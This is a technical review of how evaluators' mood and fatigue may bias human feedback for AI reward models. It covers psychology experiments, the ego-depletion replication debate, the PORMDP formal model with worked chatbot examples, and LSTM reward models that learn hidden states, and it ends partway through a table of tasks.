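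The spin did not change anyone's estimates of how often the machines paid out. Eldar and Niv conclude that mood had altered how large a reward seemed, not how frequent. The evidence is thin, because they tested groups of only 30 and 26 people, and the result in each only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The spin's effect on people's reported feelings had also faded by the second game after it.

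Their model contains a loop, which Carrillo and colleagues write in a simple additive form:

$$f_t=\text{out}_t+\delta\, m_{t-1}$$

The perceived feedback $f_t$ is the actual outcome plus δ times the previous mood $m_{t-1}$. If δ is positive, a good mood makes outcomes seem better, which improves the mood further. Eldar and Niv simulated a strong loop of this kind with a constant reward, though in their model mood multiplies the reward instead of being added to it. Mood and expectations kept oscillating because the simulated person learned to expect too much while in a good mood, was disappointed once the mood passed, and then learned to expect too little.

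This would be worrying in an evaluator, because their standards would rise and fall while the chatbot stayed the same. But the strength of the loop is hard to measure in a given person. Carrillo and colleagues simulated mood ratings with known values of δ and tried to recover them. The correlation between true and recovered values was at most 0.65 even without noise, and it fell below 0.40 with realistic noise. A developer who fitted this model to one evaluator's ratings should not trust the resulting δ very much.

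In the slot-machine experiment, mood changed how people learned about the options. For evaluators, it matters more whether mood can alter a choice directly, without any learning. *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues, 2018) tested this. People answered a general-knowledge question and were told whether they were right. A few seconds later, they decided whether to accept an unrelated challenge, squeezing a handgrip with just the right force. They would win a few euros if they succeeded and lose a few if they failed. To raise or lower people's mood for reasons unrelated to the handgrip, the researchers made the quiz easy in some stretches and hard in others, and secretly marked some wrong answers as right.

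The experiment had three rounds, with 15, 23 and 23 people. In the second round, people who reported a better mood were more willing to accept the challenge than its difficulty and stakes could explain. In the third, the researchers estimated mood from brain activity because asking about it could influence choices. Across all choices, the acceptance rate was about 4 percentage points higher at the highest estimated mood than at the lowest. Among choices that the stakes and difficulty left fairly open, the difference was about 15 points, similar to the effect of the stakes.

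These samples are small, so a larger follow-up by members of the same team is valuable. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* (Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues, 2023) tested 102 people twice with a similar quiz. After each question, participants chose between a small free reward and €30 that came with either a risk of losing money, a delay of up to several months, flights of stairs to climb or pages of a foreign language to copy. An algorithm kept adjusting the offers so that each person found the two options about equally attractive.

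People chose the costly option 5.1 percentage points more often in good-mood stretches of the quiz than in bad-mood ones. The difference was almost the same in both sessions, which were two weeks apart. This figure may understate the effect of mood, because the algorithm improved an option whenever people stopped choosing it. The earlier experiment found a difference of 15 points, but it compared extreme moods rather than whole stretches.

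Suppose a change in mood raises a person's chance of choosing an option from 47.5% to 52.5%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a change of about 0.2 in the difference between the two options' scores. For comparison, a difference of one point gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring option. A mood effect of this size would rarely reverse a clear preference between two answers, but it could decide a close one.

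It also matters how mood enters the choice. An equal boost to both options would cancel out in a comparison. Vinckier and colleagues found instead that mood changed the weights people gave to gains and losses:

$$k_g'(t)=k_g\,\big(1+k_{mg}\,\text{NPM}(t)\big)$$

Here $k_g$ is a person's usual weight on possible gains, NPM is the mood estimate from brain activity, and $k_{mg}$ sets how strongly mood changes the weight. A similar equation applies to losses. Heerema and colleagues got a better fit by adding a constant to the value of the costly option, whatever the size of the reward or cost. The two studies disagree about the mechanism, but in both, mood shifts preference towards one option, so comparing two options doesn't remove its influence.

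Mood may also make choices more random without favouring either option. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* (2025) combined daily mood ratings with a gambling task that people did at home. Those with less stable moods chose more randomly, but showed no clear difference in sensitivity to losses. This doesn't contradict the quiz experiments, because they followed each person through good and bad moods, while this study compared different people.

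### Brain activity before the item appears

The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC), a region low in the front of the brain, becomes more active when people see something they value. It is also active before an evaluator sees an answer, and if that activity happens to be high, the evaluator might rate the answer higher because of it.

In *Neural mechanisms underlying contextual dependency of subjective values* (2015), Abitbol and colleagues asked people in a scanner to rate how pleasant they found paintings, and confirmed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) reflected the ratings. According to Vinckier and colleagues' summary, people also judged a painting more pleasant when vmPFC activity had been higher before the painting appeared. In monkeys, more firing in the same region before a signal announcing a reward predicted more lip movements in anticipation of that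 reward.

A correlation between earlier brain activity and higher ratings doesn't show what caused those ratings, so the researchers also used background music to change the context. According to the Institut du Cerveau, the Paris institute where some of them worked, people liked the paintings better when they heard music they enjoyed.

This experiment resembles an evaluator's work more than any other in this section, because a pleasantness rating is a form of cardinal feedback. Vinckier and colleagues note that in earlier studies of this kind, the effect of prior activity did not depend on the item. Such an effect would cancel out when an evaluator compares two answers, but only if the prior activity is the same for both. An evaluator who spends two minutes on one long answer may be in a slightly different state when starting the next.

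The quiz experiment links this activity to mood. When recent feedback had been good, the 23 people whom Vinckier and colleagues scanned had more activity in the vmPFC between the quiz and the choice, and less in the *anterior insula*, a region that responds to pain and losses. The pattern reflected feedback on more than the latest answer, so it was not just a brief reaction to being right or wrong. People gave more weight to possible gains when vmPFC activity was high, and more weight to possible losses when insula activity was high.

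Brain scanners measure blood flow, which changes slowly, but *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* supports the same account with electrical recordings from inside the brains of 30 people, who did a quiz and chose between safe and risky options. Fast activity in the vmPFC was higher in good moods and came before riskier choices, while fast activity in part of the insula was higher in bad moods and came before safer choices. The two methods gave similar results, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of scanning. However, neither experiment changed the activity directly, so they don't prove that it caused the choices.

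### A day of demanding mental work

Most developers would probably worry about fatigue first. The most detailed experiment on it, reported in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022), kept people at mental work for six and a quarter hours. Letters appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the 24 people in the hard group had to say whether each letter matched the one three places back, while the 16 in the easy group compared it with the one just before. In another, they switched between two rules for sorting letters, often in the hard group and rarely in the easy one. Both groups worked equally long on equally dull material, so a difference between them should be due to the difficulty of the work and not to boredom or the time of day.

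After every block of 24 letters, people made four choices between €50 at a high cost and a smaller sum at little or no cost. The cost was a delay, mental effort, physical effort or the risk of getting nothing. The researchers had adjusted the offers so that each person began the day choosing the low-cost option about half the time. In simplified form, their model of these choices is

$$P(\text{low cost})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\beta(V_{\text{low}}-V_{\text{high}})+b]}}$$

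The *V* terms are the options' values minus the effect of their costs. β measures how consistent the choices are, and is the same as the rationality coefficient in the Bradley–Terry model. The last term, *b*, is a general bias towards the low-cost option, and the Bradley–Terry model has no equivalent.

Over the day, the hard group became more inclined than the easy group to avoid waiting and effort, though not risk, as shown by a relative rise in *b*. The randomness of their choices, measured by β, did not differ significantly. If fatigue affects evaluators in the same way, it would change their preferences, and collecting more of their judgements wouldn't correct for that.

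*Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) compared people who did 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work with people who watched relaxing videos. Both groups chose between uncertain gains and between uncertain losses before and afterwards. The researchers concluded that fatigue made preferences and strategies unstable. Watching videos differs from taxing work in more ways than difficulty, so this comparison is weaker than one between hard and easy versions of the same task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fatigue always pushes choices in one direction.

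The experiment by Wiehler and colleagues also suggests that fatigue can be hard to detect. The hard group remained more than 80% accurate on the letter tasks, and its accuracy did not decline faster than the easy group's. Both groups reported getting more tired at about the same rate, and people did not make their economic choices faster as the day went on. A developer who tested evaluators on questions with known answers, asked them how tired they were or timed their clicks could therefore miss a change in their preferences.

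Pupil size was more informative, because pupils normally widen while a person thinks over a choice, and in the hard group they widened less as the day went on. Wiehler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were putting less effort into deciding. A tired evaluator might likewise read less closely, although pupil size can't show which parts of an answer they skipped.

The researchers also looked for a chemical cause. They propose that hard mental work causes glutamate, which neurons use to signal to one another, to build up in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the front of the brain that helps people override habits. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate there than the easy group, while the groups did not differ in a visual region. Contrary to the prediction, the gap arose mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group. A measure of how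 freely glutamate and a related chemical moved did rise in the hard group, as predicted, and it rose more in people whose choices had shifted more. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlational.

Other work supports a role for the lateral prefrontal cortex more than for its chemistry. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) disrupted part of this region with brain stimulation, which changed people's willingness to take on mental effort. Disruption also reduced fatigue after a long series of efforts, which suggests that the region contributes to the feeling of fatigue as well as to the work. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* (2025) measured several chemicals in a different frontal region. People with intermediate levels of glutamate were the most willing to do demanding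 mental work, and those with more lactate and aspartate were more averse to it. The study compared individuals and did not follow them through a working day, so it does not test the build-up theory, but it makes it less likely that any single chemical is a simple measure of tiredness.

### The failed replications of ego depletion

The best-known theory of mental fatigue is *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, even if the tasks are unrelated. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and both then take a second test of self-control. Many readers will have heard that psychologists failed to replicate the theory.

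Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their analysis of the published studies had found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish small studies only when they find an effect, and when another team corrected for this, the estimate fell close to zero. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a later analysis that included unpublished work and found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores.

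Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a project in which 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with the same procedure and did not find the ego-depletion effect. In the preregistered study *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) used a different task and did not find it either.

Defenders of ego-depletion theory blame the tasks. The 23 laboratories had people cross out the letter *e* according to complicated rules. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary on the project, points out that people in the original version first got into the habit of crossing out every *e* and then had to resist it. Without that habit, the task may have required little self-control. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence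 of Ego Depletion*, argue that a second multi-laboratory test did not settle the question either. These objections are reasonable, but a general theory of self-control should hold even when the task is imperfect. If the effect exists, it is probably much smaller than the early studies suggested.

This undermines the idea that one difficult comparison makes an evaluator noticeably worse at the next, and the idea that the brain runs low on some general fuel. It has much less bearing on the experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, whose participants worked for more than six hours. Wiehler and colleagues tested for changes in preference, whereas ego-depletion studies test for worse performance on a second task. They also reject the general-fuel theory.

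The ego depletion episode is still a reason for caution about small studies. The main result on fatigue and preferences comes from 40 people, with a p-value of 0.02 for the difference between the groups, and it replicates earlier experiments by members of the same team. Ego depletion looked far better established than this result before large preregistered projects tested it. Of the findings in this section, Rutledge and colleagues' equation has passed the hardest tests of this kind, and the effect of mood on choices has at least appeared in a larger sample and in repeated sessions.

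### From laboratory tasks to feedback on AI outputs

These experiments give good reason to expect that an evaluator's mood depends on recent events and fades as new ones arrive. Mood probably also carries over to unrelated activities, since a rigged quiz changed people's decisions about stairs and handgrips. An evaluator who has just had a bad phone call or a string of rejected submissions is in a similar position to the people who took that quiz.

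The experiments don't show how such a mood, or tiredness, would change a comparison of two chatbot answers. People in them weighed money against drawbacks they would bear themselves, whereas an evaluator doesn't have to live with the answer they choose. A good mood might favour the bolder answer over the cautious one, by analogy with risky choices, and tiredness might favour the shorter answer, by analogy with avoiding effort. But a tired evaluator could just as well choose the longer answer because it looks thorough and they don't want to check it.

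The timescales of the experiments only partly match those of evaluation work. In the quiz experiments, mood changed over about a minute, roughly the time it takes to judge a few short answers. Vinckier and colleagues cite research in which a similar model, driven by sports results and the weather, improved predictions of how much people gambled, which suggests that the same process can work over hours or days. The match is poorer for fatigue, because the contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues did shorter and easier work than six hours of hard memory tests. Full-time evaluators who check long technical answers may be closer to those conditions.

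Even if mood changes individual judgements, the effect might not reach the reward model. If good and bad moods are equally common and unrelated to which answers appear, a shift of about a tenth of a point in each direction largely averages out. But Vinckier and colleagues found that mood declined as people went on with the task, and Carrillo and colleagues describe this decline as a robust finding. If evaluators always see the hardest questions at the end of a session, they will tend to judge those questions in a worse mood. Shuffling the order would spread the effect over all the questions, but would not raise the average mood.

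None of the experiments in this section recorded people's brains or bodies while they compared AI outputs. Wiehler and colleagues came closest by measuring pupils while people made choices about money. Researchers could test mood's effect on comparisons of chatbot answers without a brain scanner. They could put the rigged quiz between comparisons, show the same pairs of answers in good-mood and bad-mood stretches, and film the evaluators' pupils. Some pairs should be nearly equal in quality and others clearly unequal, because the results on risky choice suggest that mood will mainly affect the close ones. The answers should also differ in length, caution and tone, so that researchers can see which of these qualities mood makes more or less attractive to evaluators.

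## A formal model of feedback that depends on a hidden state

The experiments on mood each used a specific equation for a person's state, such as Rutledge and colleagues' sum of recent surprises, in which older surprises count less. Kausik and colleagues do not specify an equation. They assume only that the evaluator is in some hidden state, that this state may depend on everything in the trajectory so far, and that it affects how satisfied the evaluator is. They call this model a PORMDP, a decision process with partially observed reward-states. They first presented it at a workshop on models of human feedback and published the final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025.

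### The parts of the model

A PORMDP keeps the visible states and actions of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Kausik and colleagues add a hidden state and a rule for feedback. The table shows each part for the chatbot that answers a question about bread. In this example, each paragraph is an action, because paragraphs are easier to follow than tokens.

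| Symbol | Meaning | In the bread example |
|---|---|---|
| $s_h$ | visible state at step *h* | the question and the text so far |
| $a_h$ | action | the next paragraph |
| $u_h$ | hidden state of the evaluator | patient or annoyed |
| $w_h$ | state generator | the chance that a paragraph annoys the reader |
| $r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)$ | reward | the reader's satisfaction at that point |
| $\mathcal{H}_p$ | the *p* steps at which feedback arrives | after paragraphs 2 and 4 |
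| $o_h$ | feedback | thumbs up (1) or thumbs down (0) |

The state generator is the most flexible part. It draws the hidden state from a distribution that can depend on the whole past, including earlier hidden states:

$$u_h\sim w_h(s_1,u_1,a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},u_{h-1},a_{h-1},s_h,a_h)$$

One reader might stay annoyed indefinitely, while another might forgive the chatbot after one useful paragraph. Someone else might lose patience at the third digression, however far apart the digressions were. The reward depends only on the current state, hidden state and action, so past events affect it only by changing the state of the environment or the reader's hidden state.

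The learner observes only feedback, not the reward $r_h$ itself. The average feedback is $\sigma_h(r_h)$ for some function $\sigma_h$. If $\sigma_h$ is the logistic function, for example, a reward of 1 produces a thumbs up 73% of the time. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards at feedback steps only, so annoyance that arises between two feedback steps counts only if it lasts until the next one.

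In this model, the hidden state does not affect the visible one. This fits an evaluator who reads a finished answer, but not a conversation in which an annoyed user types a curt reply, because the user's hidden state then affects the text that the chatbot sees next.

### Following an answer through the model

Suppose the chatbot gives the rambling answer. The first paragraph is about bread in ancient Egypt, the second is about medieval bakeries, the third explains the yeast, and the fourth is a joke. The evaluator starts out patient. Each historical paragraph has a 50% chance of annoying a patient reader, and an annoyed reader stays annoyed to the end. (These numbers, and the rewards below, are invented for illustration.)

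One evaluator is patient while reading about Egypt but becomes annoyed during the paragraph on the medieval bakery, just before the first feedback is due. That paragraph has a reward of 0 with a patient reader and −2 with an annoyed one, so the chance of a thumbs up is 12% instead of 50%. The third paragraph is what the evaluator wanted, but the evaluator stays annoyed, and no feedback is given after that paragraph. The joke then has a reward of 1 with a patient reader and −1 with an annoyed one, so the chance of a thumbs up is 27% instead of 73%.

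For dueling feedback, the model runs two trajectories and applies the feedback rule to the difference between their rewards at the same step. In this example, the second answer explains the yeast at once, keeps the evaluator patient, and ends with the same joke as the first. It earns a reward of 1 at both feedback steps. The first answer's reward is −2 after two paragraphs, so the evaluator prefers the second answer with probability 0.95. At the end, the first answer's reward is −1 and the probability is 0.88. The final rewards differ even though the jokes are identical, because the evaluator is in a different state when each joke arrives.

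In this definition, each answer has its own hidden state, which depends only on that answer's text. A real evaluator usually reads one answer and then the other, and annoyance at the first may carry over to the second, which the model doesn't represent. Developers can show the answers in random order, which stops the effect from always favouring the same answer but doesn't remove it.

### Averaging over what the learner cannot see

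The value of a policy is its average total reward, and that average has to include the evaluator's random changes of state. But the learner never sees those states, so it can't learn the generator *w* from them, however much data it collects. Kausik and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that it doesn't need to. They replace *w* with a function *g*, the decoder, which takes the visible history $\tau_h$ (all states and actions up to step *h*) and gives the distribution of the current hidden state. The value of a policy π is then

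$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_p}\mathbb{E}_{u_h\sim g_h(\tau_h)}\big[r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)\big]\Big]$$

In the example, a reader is still patient after both historical paragraphs with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second paragraph therefore has an average reward of 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 0 = −1.5, and the joke has an average reward of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. The average total reward is −2 for the rambling answer and 2 for the direct answer. These totals don't depend on whether a given reader lost patience during the paragraph on Egypt or the one on the Middle Ages.

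To prove the formula, we can treat each feedback step separately, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The visible history up to a step contains the current state and action, so once that history is fixed, the hidden state is the only random input to the reward. The hidden state's distribution given the history is *g* by definition. Averaging the reward over *g*, and then over the histories that the policy produces, gives the formula.

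The lemma requires a policy that chooses actions using only past states and actions, not feedback. Suppose the chatbot could see the first thumbs up or down before deciding whether to tell the joke. By Bayes' rule, a reader who has just given a thumbs up is annoyed with probability 0.42, and the joke has an average reward of about 0.17. After a thumbs down, the probability is 0.84 and the average reward is −0.68. A chatbot that joked only after a thumbs up would do better than one that ignored the feedback, but the text alone would no longer be enough to calculate the probability that the reader is annoyed. Kausik and colleagues exclude such policies. Their learner uses feedback only between trajectories, as when a developer collects a batch of ratings and then retrains the chatbot.

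Applying the logistic function to the average reward doesn't give the average probability of a thumbs up. For the medieval paragraph, the average reward of −1.5 converts to an 18% chance, but the true share is 21%, because three quarters of readers approve with probability 0.12 and the rest with probability 0.5. A learner that converted 21% back into a reward would get about −1.3 instead of −1.5. The gap is small here, but it grows when the hidden state has a large effect on the reward.

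### Older models as special cases

If only one hidden state is possible, *u* has no effect and the model reduces to an ordinary decision process. The standard models of human feedback require a less obvious choice of *u*.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes each trajectory by a list of known features φ(τ), scores it as θ·φ(τ) with unknown weights θ, and puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, such as whether a robot ever dropped a cup, so the reward can be history-dependent. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of score to cardinal feedback. It is motivated by tasks like folding a pile of clothes, where it is hard to reward each movement but easy to check at the end whether the clothes are folded. Either model can be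 written as a PORMDP in which the only feedback comes at the end and the hidden state is the score θ·φ(τ).

The PORMDP is so general that *u* can stand for an emotion such as frustration, a running total or simply the number that the modeller wants to compute. Any psychological content has to come from restrictions that the modeller adds, for example that annoyance builds up slowly or fades with time.

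Chatterji and colleagues note that the best policy may need memory even when the features add up step by step, because their learner maximises the chance of approval, which is a curved function of the total. For example, the last choice might be between a safe action that leaves the total unchanged and a gamble that raises or lowers it by 2 with equal probability. At a total of −2, the safe action earns approval 12% of the time and the gamble 26%. At a total of 2, the safe action earns approval 88% of the time and the gamble 74%. The system should therefore gamble when the total is low and play safe when it is high, but its visible state may be the same in both cases.

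Reward machines are closer to a reader with changing moods. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *reward machine* as a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward function for each state. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in the second state, it earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

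The same move into the office earns a reward only if the robot has already fetched the coffee. The reward is history-dependent if the state records only the robot's position. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it becomes Markovian once the state also includes the machine's internal state. An ordinary Markovian reward needs a machine with just one state. But no machine of this kind can track every history, because a finite number of states can't keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened.

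A machine with the states "patient" and "annoyed" would describe the bread reader if a digression always annoyed them. But Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that a programmer writes the machine and shows it to the robot, which can use its structure to learn faster. With a human evaluator, the learner has to use feedback alone to work out the states, the rules for moving between them and the rewards.

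Kausik and colleagues also count feedback on parts of a text, single steps in a solution and snippets of robot motion as special cases of their model. In these cases, the hidden state represents what the evaluator implicitly wants, and the evaluator gives feedback at several points along the way.

### Why the theory of hidden environments does not carry over

Reinforcement learning already has a standard model for hidden states, the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In a POMDP, the learner receives observations that depend on the state of the environment but may not reveal it. A robot may be unable to see an object behind a box, for instance, and has to reason about where it is moving. (In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by contrast, partial observability means that the human evaluator sees only part of the environment.)

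The pair (*s*, *u*) cannot in general be treated as the hidden state of a POMDP, because the state generator *w* may use the whole past. This breaks the Markov property, on which the existing POMDP results rest. Storing the entire history inside *u* would restore the property, but the number of possible hidden states would then grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

A large number of hidden states can by itself make learning difficult. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for undercomplete POMDPs, which have at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The algorithm learns with a manageable amount of data if the observations carry enough information about the hidden states. In the overcomplete case, where hidden states outnumber observations, the paper gives an example in which any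 algorithm needs on the order of $A^{H-1}$ samples, with *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps. With ten actions and six steps this is about 100,000, and each further step multiplies it by ten. A PORMDP whose pair (*s*, *u*) does follow the Markov rule is overcomplete, since the learner observes only *s*.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, proved that even in the overcomplete case, learning needs only polynomially many samples if future observations reveal enough about the current hidden state. But they assume that the learner knows the reward function and can calculate the reward from what it observes. Someone training a chatbot on human feedback does not know the reward function, and the reward depends on the hidden state. Kausik and colleagues consider this difference fundamental, which seems right because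 the purpose of collecting feedback is to find out what evaluators want.

A PORMDP does not generalize the POMDP either, because its visible states must satisfy the Markov property on their own, whereas a POMDP's observations need not.

### An evaluator who remembers

Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for a memoryless policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state and possibly the step number. Kausik and colleagues use a small example to show how this approach can fail. The example has two visible states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agent starts in $s_1$, and a fair coin toss determines each later state, whatever the agent does. The evaluator approves only if the agent plays $a_2$ until $s_2$ first appears and $a_1$ from then on.

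A kitchen robot gives the example a concrete form. In $s_1$ a timer is silent and in $s_2$ it beeps. The robot should stir ($a_2$) until the first beep and then rest ($a_1$) for good, even if the timer falls silent again. With three steps, there are four equally likely sequences:

| States | Actions the evaluator wants |
|---|---|
| silent, silent, silent | stir, stir, stir |
| silent, silent, beep | stir, stir, rest |
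| silent, beep, silent | stir, rest, rest |
| silent, beep, beep | stir, rest, rest |

A robot that remembers whether the timer has ever beeped succeeds every time. A memoryless robot can fail when the timer is silent at step 3. It should keep stirring if there has been no beep and rest if the timer beeped a moment ago, but it can't distinguish these situations, so either action is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random only divides the failures between the two. The best memoryless policy therefore succeeds in three of the four sequences.

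The limit is the same for longer trajectories, because a robot that makes a mistake in the first three steps can't make up for it later, and one that always rests from step 3 onwards still succeeds 75% of the time. A learner restricted to memoryless policies therefore loses, on average, at least a quarter of the attainable value per trajectory, however much feedback it receives. A learner that also considers policies with memory can avoid this loss.

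The example proves that ignoring the evaluator's hidden state can lead to bad results. But the hidden state here is only the evaluator's memory of a beep, not a mood, and a developer could solve the problem by including in the visible state whether the timer has beeped.

### States that the evaluator brings along

Kausik and colleagues consider only PORMDPs whose decoder *g* is deterministic, so that each visible history leads to exactly one hidden state. The expected feedback at a given step then depends only on the visible history. The learner is given a set of candidate functions that includes *g*, and similar sets for the reward function and for the way visible states change.

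Under this assumption, everyone who reads the same text ends up in the same state, whether they read it at nine in the morning or after a full day's work, so only random noise can make their ratings differ. The deterministic version of the model can therefore represent annoyance caused by an answer, but not tiredness that the evaluator felt before reading it. Nor can it represent the changes made in the mood and fatigue experiments, which used rigged quizzes or hours of letter tasks to alter people's states before they saw the options.

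In a footnote to the published version, Kausik and colleagues write that they assume a deterministic decoder only to simplify the exposition. They say the theory also holds for a random decoder, as long as the reward does not vary too much for a given visible history. A random decoder can include a mood, which the generator draws as "rested" or "tired" at the first step and keeps until the end of the answer.

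Even so, the learner would aim for the highest reward averaged over moods. Suppose an evaluator is tired half the time, and tiredness exactly reverses their preference between a thorough and a quick answer. The two answers then have equal value in the model, because a reward from a tired evaluator counts as much as any other. A developer who wants the evaluator's rested judgement would have to define value differently.

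The model also draws a new mood for each trajectory, but tiredness can affect dozens of comparisons in a row, a pattern that a GLM-HMM can represent. A modeller could imitate this in a PORMDP by treating a session as one trajectory and making tiredness a function of the number of answers the evaluator has read. This would not capture tiredness from a bad night's sleep, and it would make managing the evaluator's tiredness part of the AI system's task.

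The closest match to a mood that an evaluator brings to the task is probably a *latent MDP*, which Liu and colleagues discuss in their review of earlier work. In this model, one of several decision processes is chosen at random at the start of each interaction, and the learner isn't told which. Learning is still hard in the worst case, but it becomes easier if the learner finds out after each interaction which process it was in. A developer could do the equivalent by asking evaluators after each answer how tired they are. Their reports might not help much, since the two groups that Wiehler and colleagues tested reported similar tiredness although their choices had come to differ.

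Carelessness also fits the model badly, because feedback in a PORMDP depends on the hidden state only through the reward. The model can represent a bored evaluator who clicks almost at random only as someone whose rewards have all shrunk towards zero. It would therefore assign a lower reward to an excellent answer because the evaluator had stopped reading.

### What the hidden state adds for a chatbot

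The kitchen robot failed because its visible state left out something that the evaluator remembered. Kausik and colleagues define a chatbot's visible state as the text so far, which leaves nothing out. A chatbot that chooses its next word from this state can therefore take every earlier paragraph into account and avoid the joke after a long digression without extra memory. The proof that memoryless policies fail applies to robots and other systems whose current state omits relevant history, but not to the chatbot example that Kausik and colleagues use to introduce their model.

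Likewise, if the decoder is deterministic, a reward model that scores complete answers does not, in principle, need a separate variable for annoyance. Kausik and colleagues object that treating the whole history as the state is wasteful, because the learner must learn the transitions separately for every history. But when a chatbot writes a single answer, there are no transitions to learn, because the next state is just the old text plus the new word.

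Any advantage for chatbots must come from a restriction on the hidden state that makes the reward easier to learn. For example, an answer of ten paragraphs, each either relevant or a digression, can have 1,024 different patterns. If readers become more annoyed with each of the first three digressions and no more after that, there are only four levels of annoyance. A learning algorithm that uses this fact can pool the feedback from all patterns with the same number of digressions. Rutledge and colleagues' fading sum suggests another restriction, which leaves only a few numbers to learn. To use it, the developer must be able to work out which passages are pleasant or unpleasant surprises for a reader.

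Modern reward models, however, are neural networks that already generalise from one text to similar ones, so they don't have to learn each of the 1,024 patterns separately. An explicit hidden state is useful only if it improves on this generalisation. Researchers can test that only by training models with hidden states on real or simulated feedback, as Early and colleagues did in 2022. Kausik and colleagues also assume that the learner's set of candidate functions includes the true decoder. If real readers forgive a digression as soon as they reach a useful paragraph, a model that only counts digressions will wrongly score answers that start with digressions but become useful, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same feedback may well do better.

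## Reward models that learn the hidden state from data

Nobody can write down in advance how a reader loses patience, so a model with a hidden state has to learn this from judgements. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained neural networks to do so two years before Kausik and colleagues proposed the PORMDP. Their reward model scores a trajectory like this:

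$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

*G* is the total score of a trajectory ξ with *T* steps. At each step, the function δ updates the hidden state *h* using the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and *R* then gives the reward for that step. In the rambling answer about bread, *h* could be the reader's annoyance. The algorithm has to learn *R*, δ and the starting value $h_0$ together.

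Early and colleagues interpret *h* in two ways. It may be a feature of the environment that the evaluator can see but the state leaves out, such as whether a robot has picked up a key, or it may be part of the evaluator's psychology, such as a mood or a bias in how they combine good and bad moments into one verdict. Early and colleagues find the psychological interpretation more interesting, but call the choice "a matter of taste" because the mathematics is the same.

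One of their examples is an assistant robot that learns from the satisfaction ratings of an owner whose mood varies from day to day. The equation covers this only if the robot's own behaviour explains the mood. The hidden state starts every trajectory at the same value and then depends only on what happens in that trajectory, so the model can't represent a mood caused by a bad day at the office. A PORMDP with a deterministic decoder has the same limitation.

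### From one label to a reward for every step

In these experiments, the label for a trajectory is a single number, the sum of all its rewards. The network is not given the individual rewards during training. It predicts each one, adds up the predictions, and learns to reduce the squared difference between that total and the label. Machine-learning researchers call this *multiple instance learning*, because the network has to infer what each item contributed from a label for the whole collection.

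Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key. A trajectory with 30 steps in the zone is labelled 30 if the robot has the key and 0 if it doesn't. A network without memory must give those steps the same reward in both cases. It could compensate by rewarding the place where the key lies, but this fails once trajectories differ in how long the robot then stays in the zone. A network that keeps track of whether the robot has the key can fit every label.

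To provide this memory, Early and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers forward. Training determines which information the list keeps and which it discards. They compared three designs:

- An existing design converts the hidden state after the last step into a total. To get the reward for one step, the researchers subtracted the total predicted just before it from the total predicted just after it.
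- The second design converts the hidden state at every step into a reward and adds the rewards up, so training acts on the rewards directly.
- The third design also feeds the current state and action straight into the reward calculation. The hidden state then only has to hold information about the past.

They also trained a Markovian baseline, a network that scores each step without any memory.

### Five tasks with a known hidden state

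Four of the tasks take place on a small two-dimensional map, where the visible state is only the agent's position. The fifth is a modified standard Moon-landing simulation.

| Task | What earns reward | What the hidden state must record |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | being in the treasure zone, which costs 1 per step up to step 50 and earns 1 afterwards | the number of steps so far |
| Moving | being in a treasure zone that slides left and right | the zone's position and direction |
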